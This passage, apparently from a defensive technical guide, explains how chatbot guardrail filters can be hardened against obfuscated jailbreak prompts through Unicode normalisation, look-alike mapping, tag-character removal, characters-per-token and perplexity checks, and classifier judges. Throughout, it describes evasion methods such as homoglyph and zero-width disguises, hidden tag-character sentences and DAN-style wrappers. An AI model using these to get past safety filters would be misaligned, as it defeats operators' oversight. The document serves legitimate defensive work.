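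Before removing invisible characters, an operator has to decide which characters count as invisible. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes everything in Unicode's category of format characters, which includes zero-width characters, soft hyphens, direction controls and tag characters. This misses variation selectors, which belong to a different category, and deletes a few visible signs, such as the one that marks the end of a verse in the Quran. Unicode's "default ignorable" property, which covers characters that software may skip when it can't display them, is closer to what a defender needs. Removal closes the gaps inside words but doesn't change any visible letters.

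NFKC is one of the Unicode Consortium's four normalisation forms, which use two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence treats different encodings of the same character as equivalent, such as the two ways of encoding é. Compatibility equivalence is looser and also covers variants that look different, such as a full-width "f" and an ordinary one. NFD splits characters into base letters and marks by canonical equivalence, and NFC does the same and then recombines them. NFKD splits characters by compatibility equivalence, and NFKC recombines the result. All four also put combining marks in a fixed order, so that a program can compare two strings directly.

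The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2020) gives examples of what compatibility equivalence changes. A superscript 9 becomes an ordinary 9, the single character ¼ becomes 1/4, and a square character that abbreviates the Japanese word for "apartment" becomes the four characters that spell it. Such changes make matching easier but can change the text's meaning. For example, NFKC turns 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25.

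NFKC doesn't remove the zero-width space. It also doesn't change the Cyrillic "е", which Unicode treats as a letter of another alphabet rather than a variant of the Latin "e", or the phonetic small capitals that some people use as decoration.

Look-alike mapping needs a table. Unicode's technical standard on security supplies one for the narrower purpose of deciding whether two strings look the same. Each character in both strings is replaced with a listed prototype, and the strings are confusable if the results are identical. The prototype need not be the letter the writer meant, as long as both strings receive the same one. A filter that maps the message but not the word list can therefore miss a match. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, found that the full table turns a look-alike of capital "I" into a small "l". "Invoice" written with that look-alike would become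 "lnvoice", which doesn't match a listed "invoice" even after case folding. An operator can put every listed word through the same table, in both capitals and small letters, or use a smaller table that maps each character to the letter a writer would normally mean.

The table and NFKC disagree on 31 characters, according to paultendo's blog post. One is ſ, the long s of old printing. NFKC turns it into "s", the letter it stands for, but the table turns it into "f", the letter it resembles. Applying NFKC first turns "reſund", a disguised "refund", into "resund", which the filter misses, while mapping first turns "ſale" in a quotation from an old book into "fale". Mady and colleagues mapped first, as did Shill and Nandi. Applying NFKC first keeps the table short because it doesn't have to list hundreds of styled letters, and an operator can check the disputed characters both ways.

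Case folding comes after mapping because the lowercase form of a look-alike capital can resemble a different letter. The Greek capital eta looks like an "H", but its lowercase form, η, looks more like an "n". Case folding also goes slightly further than lowercasing, for example by turning the German ß into "ss". It mainly helps a pattern filter. If the operator also runs a guardrail classifier that was trained on text with capitals, that classifier should get the text from before case folding.

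The full procedure does not change spaced-out letters, digits used in place of letters, misspellings or synonyms. Some sanitisers add steps to handle the spacing and the digits.

The steps must be repeated because a later step can produce text that an earlier one would change. Suppose a word list contains "café" with é as one code point, and a message spells the word with a Cyrillic "е" followed by a combining acute accent. NFKC can't combine these two characters into the listed é. The mapping step then replaces the Cyrillic letter with a Latin "e" but leaves the accent separate, so the word still doesn't match. On the second pass, NFKC combines the Latin "e" with the accent, and the word matches.

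### How a removal pass can create a tag character

Deleting invisible characters can also create new ones. The AWS blog post *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains how this happens in Java.

Java represents strings in UTF-16, which encodes text in 16-bit units. Most everyday characters need one unit, but tag characters have higher code points and need two, a high surrogate followed by a low surrogate. Unicode reserves the surrogate values for these pairs, so an unpaired surrogate, called an orphan, doesn't represent any character.

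AWS's example string contains a high surrogate twice, followed by a low surrogate twice. Java interprets the middle two as a tag character, with an unpaired surrogate on either side. A function often recommended online deletes tag characters in a single pass. It removes the middle pair but leaves the two unpaired surrogates, which are now adjacent and form a new tag character in the output.

AWS offers fixes for Java and Python. The Java version repeats the removal until the string stops changing and also deletes orphaned surrogates. Either measure would fix this example, but AWS also deletes orphans because many models can reconstruct a character from two adjacent ones. The Python version removes tag characters and all surrogates in a single pass, which is enough because Python doesn't combine adjacent surrogates into a character.

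Neither sample works correctly as AWS printed it. The Java code looks for orphaned surrogates by testing only the last 16 bits of each code point, so it also deletes legitimate characters whose last 16 bits match a surrogate. These include the symbols of Sutton SignWriting, a script for sign languages, and some rare Chinese characters. Comparing the whole code point with the surrogate range would avoid this. The Python code contains a Java-style comment, which causes a syntax error.

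A strict decoder prevents the problem earlier. It can reject any text that contains orphaned surrogates, because correctly formed text has none. An attacker could still put other characters between the two surrogates and tell the model to ignore those characters, but AWS points out that they would be visible.

### How much NFKC and mapping recover

Most of the measurements come from AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. They are relevant to jailbreak filters because both process text as tokens, which unusual characters disrupt in the same way. But AI-text detectors rely on statistical patterns of style and word choice, while guardrail classifiers look for unsafe content, so the percentages below don't predict how a jailbreak filter would perform.

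Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested NFKC and mapping separately on one English AI-text detector. They replaced about 60 characters in each machine-written text with look-alikes, and 41% of the texts escaped detection. NFKC alone left the figure at 41%, as expected from its definition. Mapping with a table of common look-alikes reduced it to 2%.

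The contrast is large and has a clear cause, so it's good evidence that NFKC can't replace mapping. It's weaker evidence that mapping makes a detector reliable, because at its default threshold this detector also labelled 76.3% of formal human texts as machine-written, and Creanga and Dinu didn't measure whether mapping changed that rate.

In a broader test, Shill and Nandi altered both human-written and machine-written texts from two public collections, RAID and DetectRL, and scored them with nine AI-text detectors. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of unaltered human texts and did not change it afterwards. Zero-width characters caused one detector to flag 98.5% of the human texts, and cleaning the texts brought the rate back to 1.0%. Unusual characters can therefore cause false alarms as well as misses, depending on how the detector computes its score.

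The same study compared two tables of look-alike characters. The small one had 47 pairs, chosen to cover the substitutions in RAID. The large one had all 1,861 entries in the Unicode list that map to a basic Latin character.

| | 47 pairs | 1,861 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes restored in RAID | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Look-alikes restored in DetectRL | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Unaltered RAID texts rewritten | 2.8% | 15.3% |
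| Unaltered DetectRL texts rewritten | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Detectors with more false alarms on human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

With the small table, detection of texts containing look-alikes returned to 86–104% of its normal level, depending on the detector, compared with 80–105% with the large table. Shill and Nandi concluded that the large table is worse, mainly because it rewrites harmless text and often picks the wrong letter. However, one of the four detectors with more false alarms showed the same increase when Shill and Nandi combined the small table with removing extra spaces, so the large table may not be the cause in that case.

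The small table had an advantage because it covered the look-alikes used in the attack. It wasn't built for the look-alikes in DetectRL and missed more than a third of them. An operator can build a small table from the characters found in blocked messages, but an attacker who notices can switch to others. The result therefore supports choosing entries carefully and testing them on ordinary messages, but it doesn't support any particular table size.

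The substitutions people use change over time. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, found previously unseen look-alikes in a collection of offensive tweets in every year from 2009 to 2022. They proposed asking a language model to restore the letters instead of using a fixed table. They measured success by cosine similarity to the original text, where 1 is the highest score. On 28,746 tweets with inserted look-alikes, the similarity was 0.64 before any repair. NFC left it unchanged, and NFKD lowered it to 0.62. Unidecode, a widely used program for converting text to basic Latin characters, reached 0.78, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.96.

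Unidecode probably did worse because it converts letters by sound rather than shape. For example, it turns the Cyrillic "р" into "r", but a writer using that letter as a disguise means "p". Repairing the text with GPT-4o-mini also helped four hate-speech detectors on 700 real tweets. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that were correct with the share of hateful tweets found, ranged from 0.24 to 0.52 on the raw text and from 0.56 to 0.69 after the repair. The scores after the repair were within 0.02 of those on text that people had restored.

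This approach suits hate-speech moderation better than jailbreak filtering. It requires a call to a language model for each message, and with a jailbreak, the model cleaning the text would receive the hostile instructions. A table can't follow instructions, and its output is the same every time. A language model may be more useful offline, for suggesting new table entries for a person to review.

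### A test on a guardrail classifier

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested normalisation on a guardrail classifier for Polish. They took 520 prompts written in the imperative style of jailbreaks and altered them in six ways: look-alike characters, digits in place of letters, inserted spaces, repeated letters, missing accents, and a heavy combination. On the unaltered prompts, the classifier's macro F1, an average that weights its five unsafe-content categories equally, was 0.496. The alterations lowered it to 0.405 on average, and normalisation raised it to 0.473, recovering about three-quarters of the loss.

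Little of that loss came from Unicode look-alikes, which lowered the score only to 0.477, and cleaning restored it fully. Repeated letters lowered the score the most, to 0.296, and cleaning brought it back to 0.476. The sanitiser used steps beyond Unicode normalisation to undo repeated letters, inserted spaces and digit substitutions. The classifier had also been trained on look-alikes, so it could already handle some of them.

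Górski and colleagues call the test a partly closed loop because they wrote both the alterations and the program that reversed them. An attacker could use alterations that the program wasn't written to reverse. Almost all the test prompts were also unsafe, so the test can't show whether cleaning would cause the classifier to flag more harmless text. Of these measurements, this one comes closest to testing a jailbreak filter, but it needs a follow-up with a held-out family of attacks.

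### Normalising the training data

Normalising a classifier's training text can remove useful examples, even if the classifier will receive normalised text in use. Mady and colleagues found this when they tested an AI-text detector. RAID contains each human article in its original form and in versions altered by different attacks. Normalisation turned many altered versions back into the original, and the usual removal of duplicates then deleted them. In a sample of 1,892 texts, only 1,223 distinct ones remained, a loss of 35.4%. The detector was trained on these remaining texts, which contained no look-alike or zero-width characters.

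Mady and colleagues then trained detectors on raw or normalised text and tested each on raw or normalised input. The table shows the share of machine-written texts that their simplest design detected at a threshold set for 1% false alarms on human text.

| Training text | Raw input | Normalised input |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 93.78% | 96.57% |
| Normalised | 79.48% | 94.52% |

The detector did worst when it was trained on normalised text and tested on raw text, catching 11.05% of texts with look-alike characters and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text raised these figures to 85.78% and 73.80%, and normalising the input as well raised both to 96.98%, the same as for unaltered text.

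Each figure comes from a single training run. When the researchers repeated one configuration three times, the results varied by more than ten points, so the order of the three better combinations in the table is uncertain. The collapse on the two character attacks is far too large for this variation to explain. The detectors trained on normalised text also had fewer examples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of normalisation from the effect of having less data. The results suggest keeping disguised examples in a jailbreak filter's training data and normalising the messages it checks. Training on the raw text then gives some protection if the sanitiser misses a character.

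### What normalisation damages

Deleting the zero-width non-joiner makes a Persian word look misspelled, though it usually remains readable. In Indic scripts, joiners control whether neighbouring consonants merge into a combined shape. The usual Sinhala spelling of "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" contains a zero-width joiner, and without it the name appears in a nonstandard form.

Deleting joiners also splits many emoji. A woman scientist becomes a woman and a microscope, and a family becomes its individual members. Deleting tag characters turns the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into identical black flags. Most national flags survive because each is made of two visible code points that spell a country code.

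In scripts such as Thai, Khmer and Burmese, deleting zero-width spaces can misplace line breaks and deprives word-splitting programs of a useful hint. In *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) still removed them from a collection of nearly a million digitised library books, because the scanning software had inserted them inconsistently. In a chat message, however, the user may have inserted them deliberately.

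Look-alike mapping does the most damage to genuine Cyrillic and Greek text. The Russian word "сор" means litter, but its letters all look like Latin ones, so a sanitiser turns it into "cop". A filter that lists the English word would then flag a Russian sentence about litter. Longer Russian words usually become a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic letters, so they no longer match a Russian word list, and a classifier or chatbot receives unfamiliar tokens.

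An operator can limit mapping to words that already mix alphabets, which leaves ordinary Russian and Greek unchanged. An attacker can get around this limit by writing a short word entirely in look-alikes. Cooper and colleagues collected 2,433 disguised spellings from real tweets, and 172 of them (about 7%) consisted entirely of look-alikes. For a service with both English and Russian users, checking the unmapped text against the Russian list and the mapped text against the English one is safer. A human reviewer can then review messages in Russian that match only after mapping.

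Another step is to remove accents, which exposes words disguised with combining marks. Mady and colleagues do this for English. But accents distinguish words in Polish, and Hindi writes many of its vowels with combining marks, so stripping every mark can make Hindi text unreadable. NFKC keeps the marks, which makes it safer for a multilingual service.

### Moderation results on ordinary user text

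An operator also needs to know how often normalisation changes a decision about harmless messages. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) report the closest published figure in *Phonemizing User-Generated Text*. They ran an OpenAI moderation model on 18,373 sentences, most of them from social media, before and after normalisation, but they normalised the text by writing out slang and abbreviations, such as "please" for "pls", rather than by applying Unicode normalisation.

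The result changed for 385 sentences, or 2.10%. Of these, 248 gained a flag and 137 lost one, which raised the share of flagged sentences from 7.02% to 7.63%. The rise was largest in English, from 11.29% to 12.05%, and smallest in Korean, from 12.86% to 12.90%. Jeon and colleagues didn't report which of the changed results were correct, so the extra flags may be newly recognised insults or false alarms.

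Unicode normalisation would probably change fewer filter results in ordinary English, where most messages contain nothing for it to rewrite. Shill and Nandi's small table changed 2.8% of the unaltered RAID texts, and a rewritten character won't usually change a filter's decision. The effect could be much larger in Persian, Russian or Thai, but neither study measured it. An operator can easily measure it by running a sample of past messages through the filter with and without the sanitiser and reading the ones whose result changed.

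### Deleting, marking or checking a copy

The big advantage of deleting characters from the message itself is that the filter and the chatbot receive the same text. But the chatbot also receives all the damage described above, so a user who asks for a translation of a Russian letter would get a translation of half-Latin fragments. Deletion can also join words that an invisible character kept apart, so that "car" and "pet" become "carpet". Replacing the invisible character with a space avoids this, but if the character was hidden inside "refund" to disguise it, the result is "refu nd". A pattern filter can check both versions.

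Marking means replacing an invisible character with a visible label, such as its code point in brackets. A moderator can then see which invisible characters the message contained and where. But a word with a label inside it doesn't match its entry in a word list, and the label adds tokens that may not have been in a classifier's training data. Marking is therefore better suited to the log than to the text that the filter checks.

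The remaining option is to normalise a copy for the filter and send the original to the chatbot. Lowry-Duda and colleagues use a similar arrangement for their library. They store text after a light normalisation that applies NFC and removes zero-width spaces but keeps all visible characters. To find duplicate passages, they apply NFKC and simplify punctuation in a temporary copy that readers never see. The light normalisation took about 0.17 seconds per volume on one processor core, so normalising a chat message would take negligible time.

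Normalising only a copy of the message for the filter is the best default for a multilingual chatbot, because users keep their spelling, emoji and alphabet. But the filter then doesn't check exactly what the chatbot receives. If a user writes a whole sentence in tag characters, the sanitiser deletes it from the copy, and the filter may approve a blank message while the chatbot receives the hidden sentence. The operator should therefore delete tag characters outside the three flags from both versions, or convert them to the visible letters they correspond to before the filter runs. AWS also describes a setting in its guardrail product that blocks messages containing tag characters instead of cleaning them, but advises customers to test it on their normal traffic for false alarms.

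## Flagging obfuscated text by its characters and tokens

A sanitiser that turns a disguised "refund" back into the ordinary word also removes the evidence that someone disguised it. People rarely put a zero-width space inside an English word by accident, so a filter can treat the disguise as a warning sign, whatever the message is about.

Checks for obfuscation have to run on the raw copy that the sanitiser keeps, because normalisation removes the obfuscation. They also fail if another program, such as a web form, normalises the text before it reaches the filter. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends analysing the raw input and comparing it with the normalised version. The system should raise an alert whenever normalisation removes control or format characters, and log the code points removed.

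### Counting invisible characters

The simplest check counts the invisible characters in a message, using a list of them. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) found that 130 of the 235 code points in Unicode's control and format categories had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a CSV file. Some of the 130 may be visible in other programs, so Unicode's "default ignorable" property is a safer basis for the list than how characters display in a particular program.

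Simply counting unusual characters would flag a lot of harmless text. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied hidden watermarks made of such characters, using about 1,000 ordinary sentences in each of 40 language varieties. In 22 of the 40, the sentences already contained at least one of the four invisible characters the researchers wanted to insert.

Where an invisible character appears is often more informative than how many there are. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) lists the contexts in which an identifier, such as a username, may need a joining character. The zero-width non-joiner belongs between two letters that would otherwise join, as in Persian, where adding it can change a word's meaning from "names of" to "a letter". It also belongs in certain consonant clusters of Indic scripts. Latin letters don't join this way, so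 a non-joiner in the middle of "refund" fits neither context. A filter that counts only misplaced joiners can flag it without flagging correctly written Persian. The rules cover identifiers rather than chat messages, so emoji need a separate exception.

The same standard allows at most four combining marks in a row in the display name of an email address, and never the same mark twice in succession. A chatbot operator could start with these limits and adjust them after looking at ordinary messages.

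Unusual spaces are weaker evidence of obfuscation because software often inserts them. Nemecek and colleagues recount that in April 2025 the education company Rumi reported narrow no-break spaces in long answers from two OpenAI models. OpenAI called the spaces a side effect of training. A user who pasted such an answer back into a chat would trigger a check for unusual spaces without having disguised anything.

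### Scripts mixed within a word

Unicode records which script or scripts each character belongs to. A program tests a word by looking for a script that all its characters share. "Piano" with a Cyrillic "а" counts as mixed-script because four of its letters are Latin and one is Cyrillic. Digits and punctuation count as belonging to every script, so they don't affect the result. The Unicode Consortium also treats the usual Japanese combination of Chinese characters and two syllabaries as a single writing system.

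A mixed-script check should be applied to each word rather than to the whole message. A Russian speaker asking about Windows may use two alphabets in one message, but each word will normally be in only one. Some harmless words mix scripts, such as "β-carotene" or the Russian "USB-кабель" (USB cable), but splitting words at hyphens keeps both from being flagged.

A mixed-script check misses styled letters because, as Nemecek and colleagues point out, a full-width "f" doesn't belong to a foreign script. In their measurements, NFKC normalization converted 96% of the styled variants but left 93% of the look-alikes from other scripts unchanged. An operator who wants to detect both kinds of disguise needs to run the script check and also compare the text with its NFKC version.

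The other gap is a word written entirely in look-alikes, such as a Cyrillic imitation of "scope". The Unicode Consortium warns that checking each word for a double in another alphabet is likely to flag many legitimate strings. Latin and Cyrillic share so many letter shapes that even the ordinary English "scope" would be flagged. The surrounding text is a better guide. The standard gives the example of a Cyrillic double of "circle", which is reasonable in a Russian domain name but suspicious in front of ".com". In a chat, the equivalent is a lone Cyrillic word in an English sentence that becomes an English word after look-alike mapping.

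### Comparing the raw and normalised text

The sanitiser can also report how much it changed. It makes three changes to the seven code points in the shop's "Refund". Case folding shouldn't count as a change, since nearly every sentence begins with a capital.

NFKC also changes ordinary text a little. It turns the single character "…" into three full stops, "™" into "TM" and a non-breaking space into a normal one. All of these are common in text pasted from documents. A filter can reduce false alarms by giving more weight to changed letters inside words than to changed symbols and spaces.

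The most specific version of this check compares the pattern filter's results on the original and normalised texts. If a listed phrase appears only after normalisation, the message contains that phrase in disguise. This can happen harmlessly, as when a moderator quotes a blocked message or look-alike mapping turns the Russian word for litter into "cop". But such cases are much rarer than harmless non-breaking spaces, and a long listed phrase is unlikely to match by coincidence.

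### Counting characters per token

The checks so far depend on unusual characters, so they miss text that replaces letters with digits or uses a standard encoding, since both consist of ordinary letters and numbers. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes measuring the average number of characters per token, which requires neither a list of characters nor knowledge of how the text was disguised.

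The method relies on byte-pair encoding, the procedure that builds the vocabulary of most current tokenisers. The procedure starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new piece. It repeats this many thousands of times, so frequent sequences grow into longer pieces, while a sequence that hardly ever occurs doesn't get merged. Moving each letter of "piano" three places along the alphabet gives "sldqr", which the tokeniser has to assemble from short pieces, perhaps "sl", "d" and "qr".

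The formula is a single division:

characters per token = number of characters in the text ÷ number of tokens

The filter divides the number of characters by the number of tokens and flags the text if the result is below a threshold chosen for that tokeniser. Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate this with 613 characters from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits the English text into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After each letter is shifted three places in the alphabet, the passage is the same length but takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokeniser is 2.92, so the filter passes the original and flags the enciphered version.

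To find the thresholds, the researchers took about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each in five ways: in binary, in Base64 (a standard way of writing data in letters and digits), with the three-place shift, backwards, and with digits replacing some letters. For each of four tokenisers, they chose the threshold that best separated the ordinary prompts from all the encoded ones.

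| Tokeniser | Threshold | Accuracy on all texts | Ordinary prompts flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% |

The paper doesn't report the figures in the last column, but they can be inferred from its published accuracies. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, the filter was 99.6% accurate for each of four encodings when each was compared separately with the ordinary prompts. Identical results for such different encodings suggest that the filter caught practically every encoded text and wrongly flagged the same ordinary prompts each time. If so, the overall error rate of 0.4% means that it flagged about 0.8% of the ordinary prompts, which made up half the texts in each comparison. Reversed text was slightly harder to detect, probably because some common letter sequences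 survive the reversal.

The overall accuracy is higher than 99.6% because about five-sixths of the test texts were encoded. A filter that flagged everything would have been more than 80% accurate. The estimated false-positive rate is therefore more useful than the accuracy for an operator whose users mostly write ordinary prompts.

The check adds almost no computation, since a chatbot has to tokenise every prompt anyway. It needs no training, although each tokeniser needs its own threshold. It works on the encodings tested, at least when they cover a whole English prompt.

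### Where the average fails

None of the five encodings contains Unicode look-alikes or invisible characters, so the accuracies don't show how well the method would detect them. It should work on a prompt written entirely in styled letters, because each of those letters usually takes at least one token, which lowers the average number of characters per token to about 1. The average would stay normal with a tokeniser that applies NFKC first, like XGLM's, so the operator should use a tokeniser without that step.

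Altering a few words barely changes the average number of characters per token. Suppose a DAN-style prompt has 2,000 characters and 420 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. If 20 words are altered and each takes three extra tokens, the prompt has 480 tokens and the average is still 4.2, far above any of the thresholds. Yet those 20 altered words may be enough to prevent every match in a phrase list. A mixed-script check would flag even one altered word, so the character checks are still necessary.

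Harmless text can also have short tokens. "2+2=?" is five characters long and takes four or five tokens. *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious software packages, gives the example of "Hello World", which takes two tokens (5.5 characters per token), and "\_0x50e6", the kind of name found in scrambled code, which takes six (1.2 characters per token). A programmer who asks a chatbot to explain such code would look like an attacker. The seven datasets consist mainly of written instructions and questions, so a coding assistant would probably have a higher false-positive rate than the table shows.

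Chinese and Arabic cause a larger problem. A Chinese character often stands for a whole word or syllable, so ordinary Chinese has few characters per token and looks obfuscated by English standards. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore add a second test with the tokeniser of GPT-2, an older model trained mostly on English. This tokeniser splits many non-Latin characters into several tokens, none of which is a complete character. Converting each of these tokens back to text separately produces at least one placeholder symbol per token, so the result has more characters than the original. The second test divides the length of the result by the length of the original text. GPT-2's tokeniser splits the three-character Chinese phrase for "How are you?" into six tokens, so the ratio is at least 2. The ratio is exactly 1 for English text, whether plain or in any of the five encodings.

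A ratio above 1 can mean that the low average comes from another writing system rather than a disguise. But a single emoji in an English message usually raises the ratio above 1 too, and styled letters can do the same. If the operator exempted every such message from the threshold, the filter would miss some of the disguises it is meant to catch. It would be safer to exempt a message only if most of its letters belong to a script such as Chinese or Arabic. The researchers didn't test obfuscated Chinese or Arabic, so the method's accuracy on attacks in those languages is unknown.

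### A sliding window for mixed text

A prompt can combine ordinary sentences with one encoded passage, and the ordinary sentences raise the average. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore calculate the average within a small window that moves one token at a time. In their example, the window is five tokens wide.

Suppose a text has 12 tokens with these lengths in characters: 5, 4, 6, 5, 3, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 4, 6. They total 39 characters, or 3.25 per token, which is above the GPT-4o threshold of 2.92. But the window covering the sixth to tenth tokens has only six characters, or 1.2 per token, so the filter flags the text and can show a reviewer where the odd passage is.

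However, a long harmless prompt has many more chances to trigger a false alarm. A prompt of 500 tokens has 496 windows of five, and a phone number or a line of arithmetic can push one below the threshold. If one harmless window in 1,000 did so, and the windows were independent, about 39% of harmless 500-token prompts would trigger an alarm. Overlapping windows aren't independent, so the real share would be lower, but Zychlinski and Kainan give no false-positive rate for the sliding window. An operator could use a lower threshold for windows than for whole prompts, or require a longer run of short tokens, and should test the change on past messages before relying on it.

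### Perplexity filtering

An older method uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. For each token, the model calculates a probability from the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p), where p is the probability of each token

If a language model gave every token in a prompt a probability of 1 in 20, the prompt's perplexity would be 20. Gibberish has higher perplexity than fluent text, so a perplexity filter flags prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold.

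Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested this against attacks in which an optimisation program adds about 20 tokens of near-gibberish to a harmful request. They used five models and set each threshold just high enough to pass a standard set of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter caught at least 99% of the attacks with every model, and a version with a ten-token window caught all of them. On average, however, the plain filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed version flagged 8.9%. The researchers called it untenable to drop one harmless request in ten, but thought the filter could still be valuable if the operator passed flagged prompts to other defences or used the flags to identify malicious users.

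*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes a later filter with a much lower false-positive rate. It replaces the neural network with a table of how often short token sequences occur. The filter uses an eight-token window and a threshold that lets 99.9% of harmless prompts pass, and this rate also held on a separate collection of 27,630 instructions. Like the filter that Jain and colleagues tested, it targets machine-optimised gibberish, so its results don't show how many Unicode disguises it would catch.

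How much extra computation perplexity filtering needs depends on who runs the chatbot. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that it might need none, because a model already computes the necessary probabilities when it generates text. That helps a company that runs its own model and can read the probabilities. A business that rents a chatbot will usually have to run a second model on every prompt, while counting characters per token takes only a tokeniser. The report also warns that perplexity filtering can wrongly flag code, web addresses and mathematics, much as counting characters per token does.

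Zychlinski and Kainan compared the two methods on their own data, using three small models with 270 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Perplexity alone didn't clearly separate ordinary prompts from encoded ones, but perplexity combined with characters per token did. Perplexity alone probably fell short because obfuscated text can be quite predictable. Binary, for example, contains only zeros, ones and spaces, so a model can often guess the next token. The researchers published plots of the distributions but no accuracy figures for perplexity, so it's hard to judge how much worse it performed. A larger model, or a threshold tuned to each kind of encoding, might have done better.

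Neither method helps against a jailbreak in plain English. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources, including role-play and persona prompts, on six open-weight models behind a perplexity filter. In 3,000 runs across five thresholds, the perplexity score triggered no detections, and 346 runs ended in a successful jailbreak. The other checks would also miss an undisguised DAN-style prompt, because it has normal tokens and no odd characters. Detecting such prompts requires the phrase list or a classifier that judges meaning.

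### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are obfuscated jailbreaks. A check that catches 99% of the jailbreaks and has a false-positive rate of 0.2% would correctly flag 99 prompts and wrongly flag about 2,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
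| Obfuscated jailbreaks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other prompts | about 2,000 | about 997,900 | 999,900 |

Only one alarm in 21 is correct, even though the check classifies 99.8% of prompts correctly. Zychlinski and Kainan reported the same accuracy for GPT-4o's tokeniser, but nearly every alarm in their data was correct because encoded texts outnumbered ordinary ones by five to one. Their results imply a false-positive rate of 0.8%, which would give the chatbot in the example about 8,000 false alarms.

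Blocking every flagged prompt would reject about 2,000 harmless requests to stop 99 jailbreaks, some of which the chatbot would have refused anyway. The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, or one harmless prompt in 10,000, for even half of the alarms to be correct. Blocking therefore makes sense only for very specific signs, such as tag characters outside the three flags, or a long listed phrase that appears only after normalisation.

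Low characters per token and mixed scripts are better used to select prompts for a further check, for example by a guardrail classifier. In the example, that check would process about 2,100 prompts instead of a million, so the operator could use a slower, more careful one. Two flags on the same prompt aren't necessarily stronger evidence than one, because a single Cyrillic letter in an English word can both set off the script check and lower the characters per token.

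Weak signs, such as one unusual space, belong in the log. A single entry means little, but an account that produces ten in an hour may belong to someone testing different ways to obfuscate a prompt. The log also shows when attacks surge, as in the phishing campaign with tag characters. If 10,000 of the million prompts in the example were obfuscated jailbreaks, the same check would give 9,900 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones, which would make temporary blocking much easier to justify.

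## Judging the meaning of the prompt and the answer

Checks on characters and tokens can reduce a million prompts to a few thousand suspicious ones, but they can't separate the jailbreaks from the rest. Like phrase lists, they also miss DAN-style prompts reworded in ordinary English with a new name for the persona. These problems call for a judge that evaluates the meaning of the prompt, the answer or both.

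### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a set of pattern rules, which an operator can extend with typical jailbreak wordings. A small guardrail classifier scores the whole text in one pass. A larger model can first write an analysis of the request and then give a verdict. The times below come from *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta's documentation for a small classifier, and *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of guardrail models from the Chinese company Ant Group. Both teams measured them on the same type of Nvidia processor.

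| Judge | What it examines | Time per message | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Listed phrases | Negligible | New wording, and spellings that normalisation doesn't repair |
| Small classifier | All tokens, in one pass | 19–92 milliseconds | Attacks unlike its training examples |
| Larger model that reasons | The request, with a written analysis | 3.6–7.2 seconds | Attacks that its instructions don't describe, or that manipulate the judge |

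Generating text slows the models down more than their size does. Li and colleagues also attached small classifiers, called heads, to their models. A head converts the numbers the model has computed by the last token of the message into a risk score, so the model doesn't have to write anything. With heads, even the largest model, at 9 billion parameters, needed only 57 milliseconds.

The written analysis hardly improved the verdicts. On the team's main benchmark, the 9-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 96.95% with reasoning and 96.36% with heads. On a second benchmark, adapted from five public datasets, the scores were 91.29% and 91.23%. The model was better at naming the type of risk with reasoning, and the written analysis gives a human reviewer something to check. An operator could therefore use the faster heads on every message and reasoning on the flagged messages that a person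 will review.

A judge that can follow instructions can also be jailbroken. To reduce this risk, Li and colleagues put markers around the user's text and trained the model to analyse that text rather than obey it.

### Prompt Guard 2 and altered text

Meta built Prompt Guard 2 to detect prompts that explicitly try to override a chatbot's earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to succeed. Its documentation lists DAN prompts as a target. The classifier may therefore flag a DAN wrapper around a question about the weather, but a harmful question without a wrapper is outside its scope. *Prompt Guard 86M*, Meta's documentation for the first version, states that complex jailbreaks such as DAN prompts tend to be easier to detect than simpler ones. A long wrapper presumably gives a classifier more evidence.

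The second version has a modified tokeniser, which Meta says resists inserted whitespace and fragmented tokens. That addresses one of the weaknesses that unusual characters exploit, but the documentation doesn't mention look-alike characters or give detection rates for altered text, so it doesn't establish that operators can do without a sanitiser.

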